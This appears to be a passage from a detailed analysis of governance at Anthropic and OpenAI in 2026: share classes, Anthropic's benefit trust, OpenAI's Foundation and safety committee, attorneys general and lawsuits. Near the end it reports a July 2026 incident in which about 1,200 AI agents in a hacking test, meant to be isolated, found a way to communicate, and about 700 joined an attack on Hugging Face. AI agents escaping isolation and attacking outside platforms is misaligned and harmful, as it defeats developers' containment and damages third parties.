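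With one of the trust's four seats empty, the board has six directors and can split three to three. Under the charter in force in early October, the chief executive broke ties, as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. If Anthropic kept that rule, the trust has a working majority only when all four of its seats are full.

The trustees can't tell their directors how to vote, and the directors owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders. According to Popular AI, the registration statement also says the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. But the trustees can remove the directors they elected, so a director who wants to keep the seat has a reason to listen to them. Directors at other companies usually have a similar reason to listen to large stockholders.

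The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after giving notice to the board's nominating and governance committee. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. The trust has five positions, and when Anthropic filed in October it had four trustees:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
- Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security;
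- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve;
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the US government on national security.

Anthropic's registration statement lists AI safety first among the trust's intended areas of expertise, but none of the four trustees became known for work in that field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. This probably matters less for a vote on the company's legal purpose than for a dispute over a dangerous model, where the trustees would need to judge technical evidence before deciding whether to replace a director.

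The trustees' independence from the founders is also open to question. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, calls the structure "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in Stokel-Walker (2026), *As Anthropic Goes Public*. Frazier notes that the founders helped select the first trustees. That could have helped to preserve the mission, or it could have produced trustees who are reluctant to oppose the people who picked them. Because those trustees and their successors choose each new member, the founders' influence may last for some time.

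Daniela Amodei sits on the committee that receives notice of new trustees. Its members can object to a candidate before the trustees vote but, by Zinner's description, can't block the appointment. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that a listed company normally needs an independent nominating committee, but that Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules.

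### Who could remove the purpose today

Suppose four of Anthropic's founders decide that the company would do better as an ordinary corporation and ask the board to propose deleting the benefit purpose.

If all seven seats are full and every director votes, the resolution needs four votes. The three directors elected by the general vote would need support from at least one of the trust's four directors. The trust's directors can therefore stop the proposal if they all vote against it, even though the founders have a majority of the stockholder vote.

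If one of the four wavered, the trustees could try to remove that director before the board voted, provided they learned of the plan in time. Removal would be riskier if the director held the seat that requires the additional approval, because the trustees might not be able to fill it again. If the seat stayed empty, the board would have three directors on each side. The chief executive could then carry the resolution if the old tie-break still applies, unless he had a conflict of interest.

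Once the board has approved the proposal, the statute requires a majority of the outstanding votes. Class F supplies 50.1%, so the change would pass even if every Class A share voted against it. The same applies to rewording the purpose, which Anthropic did at some point after 2021.

Public investors could decide the vote if the founders are divided, even though together they can't outvote founders who agree. Suppose three founders want to delete the purpose, three want to keep it and one won't take a side. The Class F votes are then split in proportion to the Class A votes. If holders of 70% of the Class A votes take part, and if the split counts only the votes cast, the deletion passes when about 59% of the Class A votes cast are in favor.

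All of this assumes the ordinary statutory majority. Only the charter can show whether Anthropic has added something stricter, and the difference would be large:

| If the charter requires | Could the founders provide the stockholder approval alone? |
|---|---|
| A majority of the general vote | Yes, with the Class F share |
| Two-thirds of the general vote | No, they would probably need about a fifth of the other Class A votes |
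| A separate majority of Class A | No, other Class A holders could block it |
| The consent of Class T | No, the trustees could refuse |

The two-thirds figure is a rough estimate. It counts the founders' Class A shares, which probably bring them to about 58% of the general vote, and treats Amazon's and Google's holdings as entirely nonvoting. Two irrevocable proxies that Rijo found among the exhibits let Dario Amodei vote shares belonging to two charities, which could slightly raise the founders' share of the vote.

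The cover page of Anthropic's registration statement lists no special vote for changing the purpose. According to the cover page, Class T can elect and remove its directors but otherwise has no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. This is some evidence that the trust has no direct veto, though a cover page is only a summary. Bilanz's statement that the trust can block important decisions suggests that it does have one, but the statement could refer either to a veto in the charter or to what a majority of directors can do.

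The statute probably wouldn't give the trust a separate class vote on deleting the public benefit purpose either, because under the Fox and Snap ruling the deletion would leave the trust's right to elect directors unchanged. For the same reason, Amazon and Google probably wouldn't get a class vote.

A special vote for the purpose would also be unusual, since only four of Dammann's nineteen listed PBCs had one. A sensible working assumption is therefore that the trust's board majority is the main barrier to removing Anthropic's purpose, and that the founders can meet the stockholder requirement by themselves. A clause requiring the trustees' consent would change that conclusion, because it would protect the purpose even if the trust's directors wanted to abandon it.

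The founders would also need the board's approval for a merger, a move to another state or a sale of the business. A transfer of the business to a wholly owned subsidiary would need only the board's approval.

The trust may at least get advance notice of a major transfer. According to loops, the charter in force before the listing required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain steps, including transferring most of the company's shares or a sufficiently capable AI model. The model clause covers a gap in ordinary corporate law. An AI developer could transfer its most valuable technology to another company, keep its offices, contracts and brand, and might argue that it had not sold substantially all of its assets. Notice would give the trustees time to question their directors or replace them, but would not itself prevent the transfer.

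### After the founders leave

Today the agreement of four people can be enough for a deletion. The stockholder vote becomes a more serious obstacle when the Class F share ends, because Class A holders would then have the entire general vote and a deletion would need the support of a majority of all their shares.

KSL reports that Anthropic's board will also divide at that point into three groups of similar size, serving staggered three-year terms. Staggered terms would slow an investor who wanted to drop the purpose. Such an investor would also lack a board majority while the trust kept its four seats.

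The Class T share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the founders largely to run Anthropic while Class F lasts, and the trust to run it once enough of them have left. On paper, the benefit purpose will therefore be harder to remove after the founders leave than it is now. This arrangement makes sense if the founders are the people most committed to the mission, and the filing calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It is less reassuring to anyone worried about what the founders might decide under commercial pressure.

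### Who could end the trust

The founders could try to remove the trust first. If the trust lost its right to elect directors, stockholders might elect the whole board in the general vote. The founders could then choose directors who would propose deleting the public benefit purpose, and use their Class F shares to approve the deletion. The purpose is therefore only as secure as the trust, unless the charter protects it separately.

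A charter amendment can't easily take away the trust's right to elect a majority of the directors. That is a special right of Class T, so under section 242(b)(2) the holder of that class would have to approve an amendment that removed it. The trustees hold the only share and could refuse. Overruling them would require another route, such as a term in the trust agreement that lets other people change the trust or take away its share.

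Accounts from 2024 and 2026 describe different thresholds, because Anthropic has changed its charter several times.

| Source and date | What it took to change or end the trust's powers | Still in force? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Lab Watch, 2024 | A vote by several classes of stock, or an alternative vote of 85% | No, Anthropic has replaced this charter |
| loops, October 2026 | The trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes, to convert Class T into ordinary common stock | No, this was the charter before the listing |
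| Mowshowitz, October 2026 | Founders and employees together can overrule the trust | Yes, this describes the structure adopted with the listing |

The 85% figure comes from an analysis by Zach Stein-Perlman, who obtained the charter and its earlier versions from the state. Anthropic had mentioned "failsafe" provisions that let stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent, but had been vague about how many would have to agree. Stein-Perlman found the numbers in the definition of "Transfer Approval Threshold", and wrote at AI Lab Watch that any amendment changing the trust had to meet that threshold.

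He had worried that the trust might be powerless, and finding no especially bad terms reassured him only slightly. He was still concerned because, if a few investors hold most of a private company's stock, they may be able to reach even an 85% threshold without persuading many people.

In a later analysis, loops reads the charter differently and finds no provision that would let other stockholders override the trust, since even converting the Class T share needed the trust's agreement. From this, loops concludes that the mechanism for dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was still private at the time. The two accounts may be compatible. The stockholder vote that Stein-Perlman found could have been necessary but not sufficient to change the charter, and the trust agreement could have provided the way to bypass the trustees. This would also fit Morley and colleagues'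 statement that a supermajority of stockholders can amend the trust itself.

The listing changed who can overrule the trust. Under the older rules, investors who had bought preferred stock had a large part in that decision. Outside investors now seem to have lost that role, along with their board seat. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as allowing the founders "with the employees" to overrule the trust. The founders would presumably act through Class F and the employees through Class E, which would explain why Anthropic created a class of stock that votes only on limited matters.

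The protection employees provide depends on how large a vote their class needs. If a bare majority is enough, a popular chief executive might win it within a week. If it takes 85%, a fairly small group of safety researchers could block the change. The founders can't vote Class E stock themselves, but they run the company that employs its holders and have some influence over who works there. An employee who left for a rival in protest would also lose their vote.

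The directors' balancing duty doesn't depend on who elects the board. Anthropic's filing covers what happens if someone else comes to hold the Class T share. KSL reports that even if the new holder had no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose".

This protects the purpose from disappearing automatically, but not from a new holder who wants to remove it. That holder could elect directors willing to propose an exit from benefit status. The balancing duty probably wouldn't stop those directors if they had informed themselves and had no conflict of interest. The Class F share would then be the last remaining protection, because the founders could still use it to vote the proposal down.

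### Why Anthropic added a trust

In explaining the trust, Anthropic calls PBC status the "baseline" and says it gives the board "legal latitude" to consider the company's public purpose. But this latitude gives directors no particular reason to use it, and Strine had the same worry about benefit corporations in general.

Morley and colleagues describe the trust as Anthropic's main innovation on the basic form. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, so they don't gain if its share price rises, and they choose directors, who do the balancing. The original plan let them fill a growing number of board seats. According to Zinner, they have had the right to fill four of the seven seats since February 2026.

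Anthropic also wanted a way to correct the trust if it went wrong. This was the purpose of its failsafe provisions before the listing, and in the new filing, quoted by KSL, the company says it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Trustees could be captured by a government or a competitor, or could make bad appointments. The law would do little to remove them, because the public has no right to enforce the trust. Somebody else therefore needs the power to intervene, but they could also use it against trustees who were doing their job.

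### Removable guardians and the pressure for profit

Fried and Reiter (2026) defend investors' power to remove such guardians. There is a good case for that power at Anthropic, because without it four or five people who select one another, renew their own terms and own none of the company would permanently control a majority of its board. Investors have put more than $100 billion into the business and would lose heavily if the trustees chose badly, so they have both the money and the motive to monitor them. Requiring a very large majority for removal would let investors act in an obvious failure but prevent a single fund from dismissing the trustees over one quarter's poor results.

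The *Harvard Law Review*'s "Amoral Drift" (2025) questions whether governance structures of this kind can resist pressure to put profit first. One reason for doubt is that others have the power to remove trustees. Even if nobody uses that power, the threat of removal may lead trustees to avoid decisions that would anger investors, which are the decisions the trust exists to make possible.

OpenAI is the best-known example of guardians losing such a fight. As Stokel-Walker recounts, its nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. After employees revolted and investors applied pressure, Altman was back four days later and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety, had caused the firing. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how a board would fare in a dispute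 over a dangerous product. But it shows that a clear legal right to dismiss a chief executive may have little effect if staff and investors refuse to accept the dismissal.

Anthropic's present structure protects the trust's decisions from investors better than from employees. Investors who dislike a decision can complain or sell their shares, but they can't outvote the founders. Employees have gained a formal vote and, if Mowshowitz is right, could join the founders to overrule the trust lawfully, whereas OpenAI's employees had to threaten the company's survival to reverse the board's decision.

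Employees differ from other investors because many presumably joined Anthropic for its stated mission, and some would resist an attempt to abandon it. But many also own stock or expect to receive some, so a decision by the board to hold back a profitable model could cost them a great deal of money. Class E itself carries no financial rights, but that doesn't make its holders as financially disinterested as the trustees.

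Fried and Reiter's argument therefore doesn't fit the company well now. The people who can remove the guardians are mostly insiders, whom the guardians are supposed to supervise. Outside investors might abuse a removal power to get higher returns, but they would be independent of the managers. If the founders and their employees made the same mistake, such as underestimating a risk in a model they had all worked on, the trust would be the body most likely to object, but those same insiders could overrule it.

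Directors can also face commercial pressure that doesn't come through a vote. Zinner puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing capacity and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes instead of rent for chips, at 9% interest normally and 13% during what the contract calls a breach period. Zinner cautions that suppliers' contractual rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

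If the board delayed an important model, Anthropic might miss a revenue target and lose access to some funding while still owing the same bills. Directors elected by the trust would face the same consequences as the founders' directors. They could lawfully accept these consequences because Anthropic is a PBC, but they could also sincerely conclude that the mission needs a solvent company and that the model should be released on time. "Amoral Drift" is more persuasive about this pressure than about a formal exit. Anthropic can keep its benefit purpose, its trust and all four of the trust's directors while its commitments to suppliers leave the board less and less room to choose anything but growth.

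## OpenAI's benefit status under a nonprofit and two attorneys general

The OpenAI Foundation, a charitable Delaware nonprofit, chooses OpenAI's directors, and state attorneys general can sue the people who run a charity. People who own no stock in OpenAI therefore have public officials who can act for them, which PBC status alone doesn't provide. Since 28 October 2025, the business has belonged to OpenAI Group PBC, a Delaware company that the foundation controls. From 2019 until then, the foundation controlled a limited liability company that capped investors' profits.

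Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings and California Attorney General Rob Bonta each decided not to oppose OpenAI's recapitalization in return for commitments. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments Jennings obtained. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a signed agreement with the Foundation. Several of the same terms appear in the PBC's charter.

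### The Foundation's stock and its safety committee

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, put the Foundation's stake in the PBC at 26%, Microsoft's at 27%, and that of other investors and current and former employees at 47%. The Foundation controls the PBC through a separate holding, its Class N common stock. As long as it keeps that stock, it alone appoints the PBC's directors. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still control the board.

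Other stockholders can remove up to a third of the directors in any 12 months, by a two-thirds vote. Fried and Reiter take this to mean two-thirds of the shares that the Foundation doesn't hold. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from the critics' group Not For Private Gain, counts all the shares. If votes are proportional to the stakes above, the first reading requires about 49% of all shares and the second about 67%. Investors and employees other than Microsoft hold 47%, so they would need Microsoft's votes either way. The Foundation could then appoint a replacement at once, which is why Fried and Reiter think this power is weak.

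The PBC shares the Foundation's mission to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that can do most of the work people do. On most matters, directors have the usual duty to balance this mission against other interests. On safety and security, under the charter, they "must solely consider the Mission" and may not consider stockholders' financial interests or any others.

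This rule would change the result for the imaginary board that released a risky model to save $900 million, because at OpenAI those directors would have broken the charter. A stockholder who sued could argue that section 367's minimum shareholding doesn't apply, because the claim concerns a stricter charter rule rather than the directors' duty to balance interests. No court has ruled on that argument.

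A stockholder who wanted more profit could challenge the rule, since section 365(a) requires a PBC's board to balance stockholders' financial interests with other interests, and a charter can't override the statute. The drafters seem to have expected this challenge. The charter says the rule was adopted after considering "the appropriate balance", and the California agreement ties the rule to section 141(a), which lets a charter vary how a board manages the company.

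The rule's scope depends on what counts as a safety and security issue. Fried and Reiter expect such issues to arise in many AI projects, so directors could often be free, or even obliged, to ignore profit. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not expressly covering other decisions where money and mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can require the PBC to reduce a risk or halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board and can attend the PBC's board meetings, but he is not a PBC director. A contract between the Foundation and the PBC, which OpenAI has not published, is supposed to give the committee an "effective approval right" over safety decisions.

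Kolter testified at a trial in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for two models to be delayed and had caused other delays by requesting more information, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). He said the company had not pushed back. But the committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff to help it supervise the PBC. At the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization".

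### What binds OpenAI, and who can enforce it

OpenAI's obligations come from four bodies of rules, and different people can enforce each one.

| Source | Main requirement | Who can enforce it | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBC law | The PBC's directors balance three interests | Stockholders who together own 2% of the shares, until a listing | The PBC drops its status |
| The PBC's charter | Directors consider only the mission on safety; the Foundation appoints them and can veto certain steps | The Foundation and other stockholders | An amendment, usually with the Foundation's approval |
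| The agreement with California | The Foundation gives notice of major changes and keeps its safety committee; the PBC reports publicly every year | California's attorney general | Written consent of both sides |
| Charity law | The Foundation's directors advance its mission | Mainly the two attorneys general | A change in the law |

Some terms appear in more than one row. For example, the rule on safety decisions is in the charter, and the Foundation also promised California that the charter would contain it. If the PBC deleted the rule with the Foundation's approval, stockholders could no longer rely on it, but California could still claim that the Foundation had broken its promise.

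The only parties to the California Attorney General's memorandum are the attorney general and the Foundation, though it contains many promises about what the PBC will do, such as publishing an annual report. California would therefore probably have to enforce those promises by suing the Foundation, which can replace the PBC's directors if they don't cooperate. The promises would be much harder to enforce if the Foundation gave up control.

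In Delaware's document, by contrast, Jennings stated that she did not object to the restructuring, on certain conditions. Fried and Reiter read both states' documents as leaving the attorneys general free to intervene if OpenAI doesn't meet the conditions.

### An attempted exit

Suppose OpenAI's managers want the company to become an ordinary corporation and ask the PBC's board to delete the benefit purpose.

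1. The PBC's board has to propose the amendment. The Foundation appointed all of its directors and can remove any of them.
2. Holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock have to approve it, unless the charter sets a higher vote. If each ordinary share carries one vote and Class N adds none on this question, the Foundation's 26% can't block the change. It would pass with the support of about 68% of the other shares.
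3. The Foundation has to give its written approval, because the charter lets it veto any amendment of the public benefit article.
4. At least 21 days before it consents, the Foundation has to notify California's attorney general. According to Not For Private Gain, Delaware's attorney general is entitled to the same notice.

The Foundation can veto the change even if every PBC director and every other stockholder wants it. This is much stronger protection than any known to be in Anthropic's charter, under which the trust may have to rely on the directors it elects.

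But the first and third steps depend on largely the same people. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who didn't also sit on the PBC's board. The others would propose the change as PBC directors and then decide whether to approve it as Foundation directors. Their duties differ in the two roles, and the California agreement requires annual training on the difference. The agreement also gave the Foundation until late October 2026 to have a second director who doesn't sit on the PBC's board. A month before the deadline, Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI had not named one, and that two directors appointed in July had joined both boards.

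The Foundation also has a financial reason to approve a profitable exit. By September its stake was worth close to $200 billion. It also holds a warrant that would give it more shares if the PBC's shares rise at least tenfold in value within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could bias the safety committee toward speed. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable stake.

Other ways of dropping benefit status are harder to assess. The Foundation must approve a sale of the company or of its material assets, but perhaps not every merger or move to another state. The memorandum says the veto over changes to Class N rights covers changes made "by way of merger or otherwise", but doesn't say this about the veto over changes to the benefit purpose. A merger with a shell company, or a conversion into an ordinary Nevada corporation, might therefore escape the purpose veto if it left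 the Class N rights intact. Section 266(k), which extends older merger restrictions to conversions, wouldn't apply because OpenAI Group PBC dates from 2025. The full charter may address such transactions, and the Foundation could in any case replace directors who attempted one.

Moving OpenAI's business into a wholly owned subsidiary would achieve less than it would at most PBCs. The move probably isn't a sale that needs the Foundation's approval, but the safety committee's authority extends to companies OpenAI controls, and the rule on safety decisions covers the whole "OpenAI enterprise".

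The simplest way to end the Foundation's appointment right and vetoes is for it to give up its Class N stock, since they last only while it holds the stock. The California agreement leaves that decision to the Foundation's board. The list of events that require 21 days' notice doesn't mention giving up the stock, though "a change of control of the PBC" probably covers it. Delaware's attorney general must also receive advance notice of significant governance changes.

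### What the attorneys general can do

Neither attorney general can veto an exit under these agreements. The California Attorney General's memorandum requires the Foundation to give notice but not to get consent, and the 21-day notice period doesn't start until the notice contains all the material facts. The California Attorney General can also hire experts to review the plan and charge their reasonable costs to the Foundation. An attorney general who objected would have to persuade a court to stop the change.

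Charity law provides the strongest grounds. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". The open letter Not For Private Gain (2025) cites *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), in which the Delaware Supreme Court held that those who control a charity have a special duty to advance its goals. A charity has no legal power to take an action that clearly threatens its purpose.

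An attorney general could argue that approving the deletion of the PBC's mission is such an action. The Foundation's directors could respond that an ordinary company would be worth more, and that the Foundation could do more for humanity by giving away the extra money than by supervising an AI developer. Much would depend on whether the court thought grants could replace control over the technology. The agreements help the attorneys general because they record that safety and control of the PBC were conditions of the restructuring.

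California has authority over the Foundation regardless of where it was incorporated. The memorandum cites a state charity supervision law that covers out-of-state nonprofits doing business or holding assets in California. *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust*, an advocacy document, cites *Lidow v. Superior Court* (2012) for similar authority. The Foundation has also agreed that a San Francisco court will hear disputes under the memorandum, so it would struggle to contest jurisdiction there.

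These powers also matter when nobody is trying to leave PBC status. If OpenAI's directors released a dangerous model to meet a revenue target, Section 367 would give a state attorney general no right to sue them over how they balanced profit against the public benefit. But an attorney general could sue the Foundation's directors for failing to halt the release, or for keeping PBC directors who had ignored the mission. Not For Private Gain describes this indirect route to the company through the charity that controls it. No comparable agreement gives a public official a say in how Anthropic's trustees use their power.

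An attorney general would find it harder to challenge ordinary business decisions than safety decisions. If the PBC raised its prices or cut a program for schools, the safety committee would have no role. The attorney general would have to show that the Foundation breached its duties by leaving the PBC's directors in office, which would be difficult to show from a single decision.

Officials need information to use these powers. Senior PBC managers must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. A stockholder of a Delaware corporation would have to request records under section 220 to get comparable information.

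The arrangement gives the two attorneys general the power to act but doesn't oblige them to use it. Fried and Reiter doubt that they will always have the will, the means or the political influence to confront OpenAI. An attorney general has many other duties, and OpenAI is a large employer in California, as the memorandum itself emphasizes.

### How long the agreements last

The California agreement has no end date and ends only if both sides consent in writing. They could presumably also agree to change it. OpenAI can't withdraw alone, but a future attorney general could release the Foundation without asking the public or the legislature. The Foundation's directors would still have their duties under charity law.

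The agreement also leaves California some room to reopen the matter. Bonta's decision not to object depended on OpenAI having given his office accurate information, including that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit. Aguilar and Bracy argue that no independent appraiser confirmed the deal was fair, and that a court could order OpenAI to transfer more equity to the Foundation. Jennings did hire an independent financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyze the deal for Delaware, which weakens their argument, although her announcement doesn't include Moelis's conclusions.

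A stock market listing is the most likely occasion for OpenAI to renegotiate its 2025 agreement with the attorneys general. Jesse Fried told Fortune he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked them to modify the agreement if its structure made it difficult to list at a reasonable valuation (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

As of early December 2026, OpenAI had filed for an IPO but had not gone public. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported the confidential filing on 8 June. *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that he expected the company to be ready in 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI has lowered its targets for a private funding round from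 $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, because investors were less interested than it had expected.

That shortfall only partly fits Fried's scenario. Investors may have thought the price too high regardless of OpenAI's structure. Anthropic's listing in November suggests that buyers will accept a company whose directors mostly answer to a mission guardian, at least when they want the stock enough. Fried made his forecast in June, before California sued OpenAI. The suit could make a friendly renegotiation harder, or it could lead to a settlement that changes the agreement.

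A listing might need the Foundation's approval even if OpenAI doesn't want to weaken the agreement, because the Foundation can veto most new stock that carries a vote for directors, as well as changes that particularly harm Class N. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers and the safety committee's contract will survive. Listing would also lower the minimum holding needed to sue over the balance from 2% of the company, worth about $25 billion at the valuation OpenAI is seeking, to $2 million of stock.

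### Why the Foundation and the PBC can't merge

OpenAI can't avoid charity law by merging the Foundation into the PBC, because the Foundation is a nonprofit nonstock corporation and section 363 of the Delaware Code prohibits such a corporation from merging with a PBC. Without this rule, a merger could transfer a charity's assets to a company with stockholders, where the balancing duty would replace the charity's duty to its mission.

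The section applies no matter which of the two would survive the merger. It also stops the Foundation from merging with an ordinary corporation that becomes a PBC in the same step.

Dropping OpenAI Group's PBC status before merging it with the Foundation wouldn't help much either. Section 363 would no longer prevent the merger, but section 257 of the DGCL doesn't authorize a charity to merge into a stock corporation if its charitable status would be lost or impaired.

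Section 363 restricts only mergers, so it didn't prevent OpenAI's restructuring, which kept the two corporations separate and gave the Foundation stock in the new company. Charity law governs whether such a transfer is fair to the charity, so the attorneys general had to review it.

### What recent lawsuits show

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, challenged its direction in court, accusing Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of breaching a founding agreement. He dropped that case in June 2024 and filed a similar one in August. Gioino reports that a federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026. Musk sued more than a year before OpenAI Group PBC existed, so the verdict did not test the balancing duty. Most members of the public couldn't have brought the case, because they have no founding agreement to rely on. Outsiders know about the safety committee's two formal delays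 because the trial made Kolter's and Taylor's testimony public.

California responded differently after an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its models, and about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The group considers OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule on safety decisions, though nobody outside the company knows whether the safety committee had heard of the earlier warnings.

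California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). The suit relies on law other than the balancing duty, and California could make the same allegation against a developer with an ordinary charter.

Florida's attorney general has also sued OpenAI over its protections for minors, though Florida has no agreement with the company like California's. That lawsuit doesn't depend on OpenAI's PBC status, and neither do the penalties the company can face under SB 53, California's AI safety law, if it doesn't follow the safety framework it published to comply with that law.

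At OpenAI, California could also act against the Foundation under the agreement or charity law if the evidence in its suit showed that the safety committee knew about the escaped agents and did nothing, or that the Foundation had left the committee without the means to find out. The state could ask a court to make the Foundation supervise the PBC properly before the next release.
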